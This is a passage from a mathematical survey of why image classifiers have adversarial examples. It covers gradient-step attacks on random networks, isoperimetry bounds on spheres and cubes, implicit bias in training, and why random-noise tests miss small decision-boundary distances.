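$$\frac{|G(x)|}{|\nabla G(x)|}.$$

In a real network the gradient does change, and this forecast can be wrong. For any step u, the error of the linear forecast satisfies

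$$|G(x+u) - G(x) - u\cdot\nabla G(x)| \le |u| \max_{|v|\le|u|} |\nabla G(x+v) - \nabla G(x)|.$$

Bartlett and colleagues therefore require that, within roughly the forecast distance, the gradient changes by much less than its own length. A step slightly longer than the forecast distance then crosses the boundary. For example, if the gradient changes by at most half its length within twice the forecast distance, the slope along the step stays at least half its initial value, so a step of twice the forecast distance brings the score to zero or below. The same assumption limits how fast the score can fall in any direction, so no step shorter than two thirds of the forecast distance can change the label. Under the original requirement, one gradient step is therefore close to the shortest step that changes the label.

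One can also write the condition with β, the limit on how fast the gradient changes. If

$$|\nabla G(x)|^2 \ge 2\beta\,|G(x)|,$$

then the boundary is at most 2|G(x)|/|∇G(x)| away. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes both sides by the same factor, so the test does not depend on how the network scales its scores.

A small β makes this inequality easier to satisfy. A small Lipschitz constant makes it harder to satisfy, because it keeps the gradient on the left-hand side small, and it also enlarges the certified radius. The condition is therefore about the smoothness of the gradient. Without that smoothness, a steep score may not lead to an adversarial example. For example, if a score starts at 1 and falls with a slope of 1, a linear approximation predicts that it will reach zero one unit away, but if the score levels off at 0.5, a step in that direction never reaches zero.

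A classifier can also meet the condition without being fragile. The linear classifier that separates bright from dark pictures meets it with β = 0. The forecast distance for a bright picture is 97, which is too large for an adversarial example when a uniformly bright picture is a vector of length 291. A proof of fragility has to show both that the gradient is steady and that the score is small compared with the gradient.

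### Why random weights give a distance of 1/√d

Networks start training with random weights, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the neurons add no constants to these sums, multiplying the network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It follows that the output G(x) equals ∇G(x)·x, which is the length of the gradient times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them.

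In a fully connected network with random weights, the gradient at x is equally likely to point in any direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. The forecast distance is therefore

$$\frac{|G(x)|}{|\nabla G(x)|} \approx \frac{|x|}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, √d is 388, so the predicted distance is about 0.26% of the length of the image vector. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that adversarial examples for a random linear classifier can get essentially no closer than this.

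It remains to prove that the gradient changes little over that distance. A ReLU network has no finite β, because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient by a small constant plus a term that grows with distance. In a wide network each neuron contributes little, so a few switches hardly affect the gradient.

### The sequence of theorems

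Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind for Euclidean distance. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, each far narrower than the one before it. For any given nonzero input x, following the gradient along a path of length |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The attacker recomputes the gradient continually along the path, so its direction can change, and the proof only has to show that it stays large.

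At any input, the gradient of a ReLU network is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive neurons set to zero. Daniely and Schacham show that a random matrix from many dimensions to few has a minimum stretch in every output direction, even with a large share of its columns deleted. Multiplying these minimums over the layers gives a lower bound on the length of the gradient. The bound holds throughout a ball around the input x, because few of the strongly active neurons switch off inside it. The output at x is small enough that a steady decrease across that ball changes its sign. The result holds for any input distribution, including those for which some other classifier is robust.

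Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a single step is enough for networks with one hidden layer, without requiring that layers shrink. They give the input a length of √d. They estimate that the output has a size of about 1, that the gradient is longer than some constant, and that for smooth activation functions (the function each neuron applies to its sum) the second derivatives are at most about 1/√d, a bound that plays the role of β. The gradient therefore barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, the length of the input, and the attack needs a distance of only about 1.

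ReLU networks have no second derivatives at their corners, so for these networks Bubeck and colleagues count how many neurons switch on or off. The chance that a given neuron switches between x and a point at distance R is at most about R√(2 ln d/d), which is small when R is far below √d. They also note that in ReLU networks, a direction that depends only on the weights could replace the gradient. The same direction would then work for different inputs, as researchers had already observed in trained networks.

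Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Widths may rise and fall as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with a power of the logarithm of the widest. They split the change in the gradient between x and a nearby point into one term per layer, each depending on which neurons in that layer switch. They bound each term for all nearby points using the width of the narrowest earlier layer, because the later layer's input has passed through that bottleneck and varies in only that many dimensions. The constant in their bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with depth. If it doubled with every layer, ten layers would multiply the bound by 1,024. That is more than √d for a photograph, so the theorem would guarantee nothing useful.

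All these proofs limit how wide the network may be. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, found this puzzling because extremely wide networks behave much like moderately wide ones in other respects. They removed the upper limit and allowed nearly any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. They could do this because their proof requires the score to be nearly linear only along the line of attack, rather than throughout a ball around x.

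This line depends on the weights, so we cannot treat the weights as random once we know its direction. Montanari and Wu observe that, in the first layer, the neurons' response to x depends only on the component of the weights along x. The components at right angles to x remain random, so we can redraw them independently and calculate the output at the end of the step. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers deeper networks.

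For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and an input of length √d, their formulas give an output that is approximately normal with variance 1/2. A step of four times the gradient has a length of about 2.8 and moves the output by about 2 in the direction of zero. This flips the label if the output was within 2 of zero, which is the case in about 99.5% of random networks. With d = 150,528 inputs, the step is about 0.7% of the length of the input.

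Image classifiers have often been convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so their weight matrices have far fewer independent random entries. Daniely and Mehalel proved that, for a given input with bounded values, a single gradient step of constant length flips the label of such a network with probability at least 0.95. Daniely had shown in 2025 that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks, but at a larger distance and without a method for finding them. The new proof splits each layer into separate frequencies, as in Fourier analysis. A convolution acts on each frequency independently, so one large structured matrix becomes many small ones, and standard results on random matrices limit how much each can stretch its input. The proof needs a smooth activation function, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that ReLU networks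 behave the same way.

| Result | Network | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, fixed depth | shrinks sharply at each layer | ReLU | many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | less than exponential in d | smooth or ReLU | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, fixed depth | narrowest layer not too narrow | ReLU | one step |
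| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, fixed depth | any, if it grows with d | almost any | one step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, fixed depth | limited growth between layers | smooth | one step |

The perturbation is of order |x|/√d in every row, apart from logarithmic factors in the first row and a factor in Montanari and Wu's theorem that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Success means only that the label changes, because a random network has no true classes to compare the label with.

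### Very deep random networks

The restriction to a fixed depth is partly necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that, with probability at least 0.9, a sufficiently wide random ReLU network with at least d³ layers is almost constant on the unit sphere. Its outputs there differ by a fraction of at most about √(log d/d), so they all have the same sign. Each layer makes the representations of different inputs more alike, until almost no difference remains. Because the output scales with the length of the input, the network gives every nonzero input the same label and has no adversarial examples.

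The gradient at a typical input is still so long that extrapolating from it wrongly predicts a nearby decision boundary. The argument from random angles does not depend on depth, so the predicted distance is still about |x|/√d. There is no boundary at that distance, so the slope must change along the way. Here the lack of gradient smoothness protects the network, but the protection is useless because the network does not distinguish between any two inputs.

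For digit images with 784 pixels, d³ is about 482 million layers, far more than any practical network has. Bartlett and colleagues do not know how sensitivity declines between a fixed depth and d³ layers. Montanari and Wu add that the example depends on the network giving every input the same label. If each label covered a substantial share of a high-dimensional sphere, adversarial examples would exist for geometric reasons, although a single gradient step might miss them because very deep random functions are rough.

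### Flat boundaries and random noise

An earlier theorem, from *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), applies to trained networks as well as random ones. It assumes that the decision boundary, rather than the score, has low curvature. Each boundary point has two balls, one on each side, which are the largest that touch the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius among all these balls. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R, however steep the score is.

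The linear score with d = 150,528 inputs has a flat boundary, and the best step moved that score about √d, or 388, times as far as a random step of the same length. So if a flat boundary is at distance r from x, the distance to it along a random line is roughly r√d.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same relation holds for curved boundaries if κr is below a small constant divided by d. The condition is strict because the random line is long. Over its length of r√d, a curved boundary departs from its tangent by about κr²d/2, which must be small compared with r. For the photograph, their constants require the radius of curvature to be at least 750,000 times r.

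They also considered an attacker who chooses the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The distance is then about r√(d/m), under a looser limit on curvature. If m is 1% of d, the attack is about 10 times as large as the unrestricted one but may still be too small to see.

This prediction was accurate for trained networks. Fawzi and colleagues tested the small network LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked almost straight, except where the boundaries between different pairs of classes met. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the slices support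 the theorem's assumption but do not confirm it over the whole boundary.

The theorem explains why random noise does much less harm than a chosen perturbation, but it determines only the ratio between the distances that each must move an input to change its class. That ratio is the same for the robust classifier of bright and dark pictures as for a fragile linear classifier, so the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial changes are small.

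### Training can prefer fragile networks

Random weights could provide that explanation if trained networks kept the relevant properties. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) caution in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that they may not. In an earlier small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that |x|/√d was 1, and gradient descent changed the networks' labels for most of 1,000 images within a distance of a few units. This is compatible with their theorem, but the networks had 100 neurons in every hidden layer, so they did not meet its assumption about shrinking widths.

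Vardi and colleagues instead analysed training directly, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their n training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. They first construct a robust network by giving each training input its own neuron, which outputs 1 at that input and 0 at all the others, even after a moderate perturbation. If the inputs are exactly at right angles, this network withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/4. With d = 10,000, the inputs have length 100 and the network withstands perturbations of length up to 25.

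Training does not find this network. Vardi and colleagues consider gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and two common training objectives, the logistic and exponential losses. Earlier theorems show that once gradient flow has classified all the training data correctly, the direction of the weights approaches a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training input a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. This tendency is called an implicit bias because the training objective has no term that favours small weights.

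Every network that meets those conditions is fragile if both classes are well represented and n is at most about d/(3M), where M is the largest value of |⟨x, x′⟩| + 1 over pairs of different training inputs x and x′. A single perturbation of size about √(d/n), added to inputs in one class and subtracted from inputs in the other, changes the predicted label of every training input. It points along the sum of the inputs in class A minus the sum of those in class B. Because it depends only on the training data, it works against every network of this type that gradient flow might reach. This matches the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often work against others.

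A simple example shows why a network with small weights can be fragile. Take n = 3,332 training inputs in d = 10,000 dimensions, all exactly at right angles to each other, with half in each class. Two neurons are enough to classify them. The first neuron's weights are the sum of the class A inputs divided by d, and the second's are the same for class B. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is 1 on every A and −1 on every B. The squares of all the weights add up to about 2.3, compared with about 6,700 for the robust network with one neuron per input. But a change of length just over √(d/n), or 1.73, flips the label of every training input. Each training input contributes a small amount to the shared weights, and the perturbation acts on all of these contributions at once, so its effect grows in proportion to n while its length grows only with √n.

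The robust and fragile networks in this example agree on all the training data, so the fragility comes from which one training finds, not from the data or from what the network can represent. The theorem holds for any network width and any starting point, provided that training reaches zero loss.

However, the theorem severely limits the amount of data. For random inputs on the sphere, Vardi and colleagues bound the inner products by √d log d. In 10,000 dimensions this is about 920, so the theorem covers only three training inputs. They extend it to larger datasets in which only a limited number of inputs lie exactly at the smallest margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation changed almost all labels even when there were many more training inputs than dimensions. This result makes the mechanism more plausible for larger datasets, but the proof covers only networks with a single hidden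 layer.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), which also studies ReLU networks, describes how this bias improves accuracy on new inputs but reduces robustness. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data confined to a few dimensions of the input space, the setting in which Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting occurs.

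Gradient training sometimes leads to a robust solution. For a linear score w·x, the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training input, at a distance of 1/|w|. The bias towards small weights therefore leads to the linear classifier of this form that is most robust on the training data. Vardi and colleagues' result is surprising because this equivalence fails with just one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

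Changing the training objective can also make a network more robust without removing its near-linearity. Bartlett and colleagues compare two training approaches. Madry and colleagues identified near-linearity around the data as a cause of adversarial examples and tried to remove it through training. Qin and colleagues kept it and trained their networks to withstand a single gradient step. This can work because, if the gradient is nearly constant around an image, a gradient step is close to the strongest attack of its length. A network that withstands the step with some margin will therefore also withstand other changes of that size.

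## Theorems on data in many dimensions

Another group of theorems derives limits on robustness from how the data are spread out. The proofs about random and trained networks rely on the network's weights or how training sets them, but these theorems assume nothing about the classifier. They apply whether its scores are smooth or jagged, and whether it is a neural network, a decision tree or a person.

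### Isoperimetry on a sphere

Most of these theorems use a property called isoperimetry. A distribution has this property if almost all of its points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. The standard example is the uniform distribution on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. The "law of robustness", a theorem on how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly, also assumes isoperimetry.

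Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The errors might be scattered in many small patches or gathered in one large region. The isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all regions of a given area, a round cap has the least surface within any given distance of it. Gathering the errors into a cap therefore keeps as much of the sphere as possible away from them, but almost every point on the sphere is still close to the cap.

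To see why, let the cap consist of all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height. The squares of the 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/500. The first coordinate of a random point is therefore roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of

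$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.10.$$

A typical point has a first coordinate near zero and is only about 0.10 from the cap. About 98% of all points are within 0.2 of the cap. By comparison, two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

The same calculation gives a very different result in three dimensions, where a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98 and is 1.27 away from a point on the equator.

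A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent these nearby errors. Let G be the correct class's score minus the other class's, with Lipschitz constant L = 1. G is zero or negative at every error, so it is at most 0.10 at a point 0.10 away from an error. Any smooth classifier with a 1% error rate on this sphere therefore has small margins and small certified radii at typical points.

### Two concentric spheres

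Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on data of this kind, drawn from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere, of radius 1, is one class, and the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, is the other. Each training input was a new random point, so a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons trained on 50 million points. It made no errors when tested on 10 million random points from each sphere.

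They still found errors by searching for them. Their attack follows the gradient but returns to the sphere after every step, so the true class never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. When they drew 10,000 random points from the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

The theorem in the paper is the calculation for the cap, applied to any error rate. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

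$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This number grows very slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million limits it to 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance, so 20 million correct answers are compatible with an error 0.18 away from a typical point.

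The theorem gives only an upper limit on the average distance to an error, and a network's errors could lie much closer. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, including one with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights, on training sets of various sizes. Throughout training, as long as errors were common enough to count, the average distance stayed close to the limit. On this dataset the networks are about as robust as their error rates allow, so the shape of their boundaries needs no separate explanation.

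A distance of 0.18 is less alarming than it seems, because the two spheres are only 0.3 apart. Even an ideal classifier, with its boundary halfway between them at radius 1.15, changes its label when an input on the inner sphere moves 0.15 straight outwards. This is a shorter distance than 0.18, but the label change is not an error, because points between the spheres have no true class.

Dimension also matters in the experiment. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with 10 to 90 dimensions, their attack eventually stopped finding errors. In 100 dimensions it still found errors, at an average distance of about 0.7. A failed attack doesn't prove that no errors exist, but the trend agrees with the formula.

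### Classes spread over a cube

If each colour value lies between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube rather than a sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves limits for both shapes. It also replaces the assumption of uniform data with a weaker one, that no class is too concentrated anywhere. For a class c, let $U_c$ be its highest probability density divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the cube. $U_c$ is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and 2 if it is spread evenly over half of it.

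Consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, which is true of every class except possibly one. The other labels cover at least the remaining half. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, only a fraction $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of its volume is farther than ε, in the l2 norm, from that half. An image of class c that the classifier labels correctly and stably must be in this remote part. Since the class's density is at most $U_c$, the share of its images there is at most

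$$U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

All its other images are either misclassified or within ε of a different label.

With $U_c = 2$ and ε = 1, this share is 0.06%. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a distance of 1 is less than a change of one brightness level in every value. The theorem therefore guarantees that a change too small to see can alter the label of almost every image in such a class. A companion result, for attackers who change a few values by any amount, shows that changing 1,000 of the 150,528 values is enough for at least 99.5% of the images in the same class. For the l∞ norm, the guarantee on the cube is much weaker, and the paper gives reasons to think it cannot be improved much.

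All of this depends on $U_c$, and a class that fills half the cube consists almost entirely of images that look like static. The guarantee weakens quickly for other data, as the classifier of bright and dark pictures shows. Suppose every value in a dark picture is drawn at random from between 0 and 0.5, and every value in a bright picture from between 0.5 and 1. Each class then occupies a fraction $2^{-150528}$ of the cube, so $U_c$ is $2^{150528}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. This is consistent with the linear classifier's boundary being 97 away from a typical picture.

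Dimension alone therefore doesn't determine the limit. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* illustrates this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. If every possible classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at distance ε with a certain probability, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at distance bε with the same probability, and the reverse is also true. The norm of each image also grows by a factor of b, so the distance stays the same relative to the norm. Tanay and Griffin saw the same property in enlarged 3s and 7s, but they tested only two classifiers, whereas this theorem concerns the limit for all possible classifiers.

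Ordinary networks trained on the enlarged digits became easier to fool. For networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, the distance needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from training. The paper also compares digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The networks for photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes at least part of the difference to the photographs being less concentrated, which would mean a smaller $U_c$. This is plausible, but nobody knows $U_c$ for either dataset, and photographs may simply be harder to learn.

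### Every image a screen can show

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about density by counting images. Only finitely many images are possible with a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one of these images and at most half of them. They form a network of all possible images by linking any two that differ in exactly one colour value. A known isoperimetric result for such networks limits how many images in a class can be many links away from every image outside it.

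For images n pixels wide and high with three colour values per pixel, they prove that in any interesting class, fewer than a fraction r of the pictures can withstand all changes to

$$2 + n\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{r}}$$

colour values. With n = 224 and r = 1%, this is about 633 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%. With 256 brightness levels, a related bound gives an l2 distance of about 6.3, the same as changing every value by four levels.

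They also show that no general theorem can do much better, because one simple classifier comes within a constant factor of the limit. It adds up all the colour values and compares the total with half the maximum. In one of its two classes, at least 60% of the pictures keep their class after any change to 36 values. The theorem rules out that level of robustness for changes to 303 values. Both numbers grow in proportion to the width of the image.

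A picture made of random values almost always has an average close to 0.5, so it is typically within about 0.3 of the brightness classifier's boundary in the l2 norm, compared with 97 for a typical bright picture. This difference comes from the pictures, since the classifier and its Lipschitz constant are the same in both cases.

The theorem gives every possible picture equal weight, so "99% of the pictures labelled 'cat'" means 99% of everything the classifier would call a cat, including a vast number of pictures that are mostly noise. Real photographs of cats are such a small part of this set that they could all be in the remaining 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that some small change to a typical photograph would change its label.

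Dai and Gifford apply their result to human judgement with a thought experiment. A person looks at pictures and labels each one or leaves it unlabelled. A computer stores the answers, so the same picture always gets the same answer. If the person leaves random static unlabelled, then at least half of all possible pictures are unlabelled, and the labelled pictures together form an interesting class. The theorem then implies that a small change would turn most of the pictures the person would label into pictures they would leave unlabelled.

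Dai and Gifford use line drawings as an example of small changes that alter what a picture shows. Drawing the outline of a parachute over a photograph, or over static, alters few pixels but adds a parachute that anyone can see. A good classifier ought to change its label in such cases, so Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to every small change. Their theorem therefore does not distinguish useful sensitivity to small changes from a defect.

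### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, also prove a limit for every classifier, but they assume that the process producing the data is smooth. Each image in their theorem is g(z), where z is a list of d independent normal random numbers and g is a fixed function, the generator. Image-generating networks often work this way, and each direction in the space of z may control something like lighting or pose. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, changing z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt.

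The classifier divides the possible values of z into regions with different labels. Normal distributions have isoperimetry, so most values of z are within a distance of about 2 of a region with another label, however large d is. The generator turns this into a change of at most 2L in the image. More precisely, if no label covers more than half of the images, at least a fraction

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

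of them are within a distance η of another generated image with a different label. For η = 2L this is 83%.

How much a change of 2L matters depends on the length of the images. If we scale the images so that their average length equals that of z, about √d, then with L = 1 this change is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. A smoother generator, with a smaller L, lowers the robustness that any classifier can attain, whereas a smoother score function gives a larger certified radius for the same margin.

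The lower bound on vulnerability rises with the number of equally common labels. With two, at least 68% of images are within L of a label change, and with ten, at least 89% are. The bound for two labels cannot be improved in general, because a classifier whose boundary is flat in the space of z can reach it exactly.

In this theorem, the attacked image is always another image that the generator could have produced. An attacker who can alter pixels freely may need a smaller change, but the best attainable robustness falls by at most half. Given any classifier, one can build another that replaces each input with the nearest generated image before labelling it. Suppose the original classifier gives a generated image x the same label as every other generated image within distance r. If an attacker moves x by less than r/2, the generated image nearest to the attacked input is also less than r/2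 from it, since x itself is that close. That image is therefore less than r from x, so the new classifier's label stays the same.

The theorem holds for every classifier, including one that labels every generated image correctly. For that classifier, an image and its close neighbour with a different label really belong to different classes. A smooth generator with many independent inputs therefore cannot keep common classes far apart. The paper itself concludes that either small changes to natural images can also fool people, or no smooth generator with a large d describes natural images. The second possibility is plausible, because a generator that jumps from one class to the next can leave a gap between them, and distances between differently labelled images in common datasets suggest that such gaps exist.

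### Why random tests miss the weakness

Gilmer and colleagues' network passed 20 million random tests while having errors close to typical points. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, study a similar failure, in which a tester adds random noise to an input to see whether its label is stable. Suppose a flat boundary is a distance ε from an input in n dimensions, and the tester draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ around that input. The probability that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

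$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

In two dimensions with δ = 2ε, this is 0.375, so a tester would probably find the boundary in a few draws. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is below $10^{-190}$, so a tester would never find the boundary by chance, even though a step half as long in the right direction crosses it.

This effect requires a small positive distance between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analyse data that get closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise continues to change the labels of those data with a fixed probability. The weakness stays hidden when inputs are close to the boundary compared with their own size but far from it compared with the part of the noise that points towards it.

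In their main theoretical model, a highly accurate classifier is still vulnerable at nearly every point. The two classes are balls of radius 1 whose centres are slightly apart. With 10,000 dimensions, uniform data and centres 0.1 apart, the most accurate classifier puts its boundary midway between the centres and misclassifies fewer than two points in a million. Nearly every point is about 0.05 from this boundary, yet random noise of length 0.5 moves only about four points in a million across it. The boundary is flat and the classifier's score can have L = 1, so the short distances come from the closeness of the classes. However, the balls overlap, so a point that has crossed the boundary could have come from either class, and whether it counts as an error depends partly on how "error" is defined.

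Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic sign images, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, with 1,000 classes. For each image, they used the gradient to look for an adversarial change. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its length and recorded whether any caused an error.

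| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
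| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several pairs of classes. They support the claim that noise comparable in length to an attack rarely reveals the weakness, and the ImageNet figures suggest that the weakness is even harder to find in more dimensions.

But the theorem for a flat boundary fails to predict the rates for longer noise. For CIFAR-10 and noise 10 times as long as the attack, it limits the chance of an error to about one in 10 million per draw. Over 2,000 draws, errors should then appear for at most 0.02% of images, but Sutton and colleagues found them for 40.57%. The boundary may bend towards the image farther out. Or the attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary, since it searched along a single direction. If it overestimated the distance by a factor of about 1.7, 2,000 draws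 would produce about one error on average even with a flat boundary.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that adding random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples or to train classifiers to resist them. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with even large random noise did little to reduce vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy.

### Errors, spread and true labels

Gilmer and colleagues' bound applies only to a classifier that makes errors, and they found a network that makes none. It squares the values in its single hidden layer and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, it compares

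$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

with 1. It classifies both spheres perfectly exactly when every coefficient $\alpha_i$ is between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. Trained on 50 million points, it met this condition. The network's score is a polynomial, which has derivatives of every order, and there is no misclassified point anywhere on either sphere.

With a million training points, the same design made no errors on 20 million random tests, although well over half of its coefficients (the paper reports both 325 and 394) were outside the permitted range. At a typical point, every $z_i^2$ is close to 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too high. If that coefficient is 1.2, the sum reaches 1.2 on the axis, and the network classifies a point on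 the inner sphere as being on the outer one.

Training did not reliably preserve a perfect solution either. Gilmer and colleagues started one network at a perfect solution, with all its coefficients in the permitted range, and continued to train it. Its average loss fell but worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and a few coefficients outside the permitted range hardly affect those points.

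The theorems also require the data to be spread out in the right way, and real digits are not. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit in l2. A convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were on average only 1.3 away. A bound that depends only on the error rate could not explain such a short distance, because the errors of a classifier with a slightly higher error rate could be five times as far away. In a direction in which digits hardly vary, they constructed a set that contains only 0.01% of the digits but is on average 0.084 away from them. A network that errs in such directions is fragile because of where its errors are, as in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting.

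The theorem for the cube applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* counts a nearby image as adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from the class of the original, even if the true class has changed too. If two classes each fill half of the cube, a classifier that labels every image correctly still has such "adversarial examples" within a distance of 1 for more than 99.9% of images. Diochnos and colleagues recommend also requiring the label to be wrong, and under that definition the classifier has none. Dai and Gifford's theorem and the one on smooth generators have the same limitation. By contrast, Gilmer and colleagues' attack stays on its sphere, so it finds only genuine errors.

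According to an informal version of these results that has circulated in online discussion, any model that learns a boundary in a high-dimensional space and is built mostly from linear units will be vulnerable to small perturbations if it makes any errors at all. For uniform data on a sphere, the condition about linear units is unnecessary because the bound covers every classifier. But even there, making some errors does not guarantee vulnerability. If a classifier errs only within 0.1 of one particular point on the sphere, a typical point is about 1.3 away from the errors. The bound gives a short distance only when the probability of an error is large enough.

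For other data, even a substantial error rate may not guarantee that a small perturbation can change the label. Suppose the classifier of bright and dark pictures has to recognise sunlit scenes, and 1% of the photographs of such scenes are so underexposed that their average value is 0.25 instead of 0.75. The classifier wrongly calls these dark. Although it is linear, has 150,528 inputs and misclassifies 1% of the sunlit scenes, an attacker still has to move a normally exposed photograph by 97 to change its label.

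## Proofs that smooth and robust classifiers exist, and what they cost

If the classes are far enough apart, there is a classifier that labels every input correctly, even after any small change, and whose score function has a moderate Lipschitz constant. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved this with a short construction in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and argued that standard image datasets have classes this far apart. Other theorems show that such a classifier may need a very large network, or that training may not find it.

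### A score built from distances

Suppose any two inputs with different true classes are at least 2r apart, in the same norm that limits the attacker. For each class i, let $D_i(x)$ be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier gives x the label with the smallest $D_i$. (The score is $-D_i$ if the highest score is to win.)

Two facts about $D_i$ are enough for the proof:

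- If x moves by a distance t, its distance to the nearest member of any class changes by at most t. Each $D_i$ therefore changes by at most t/r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.
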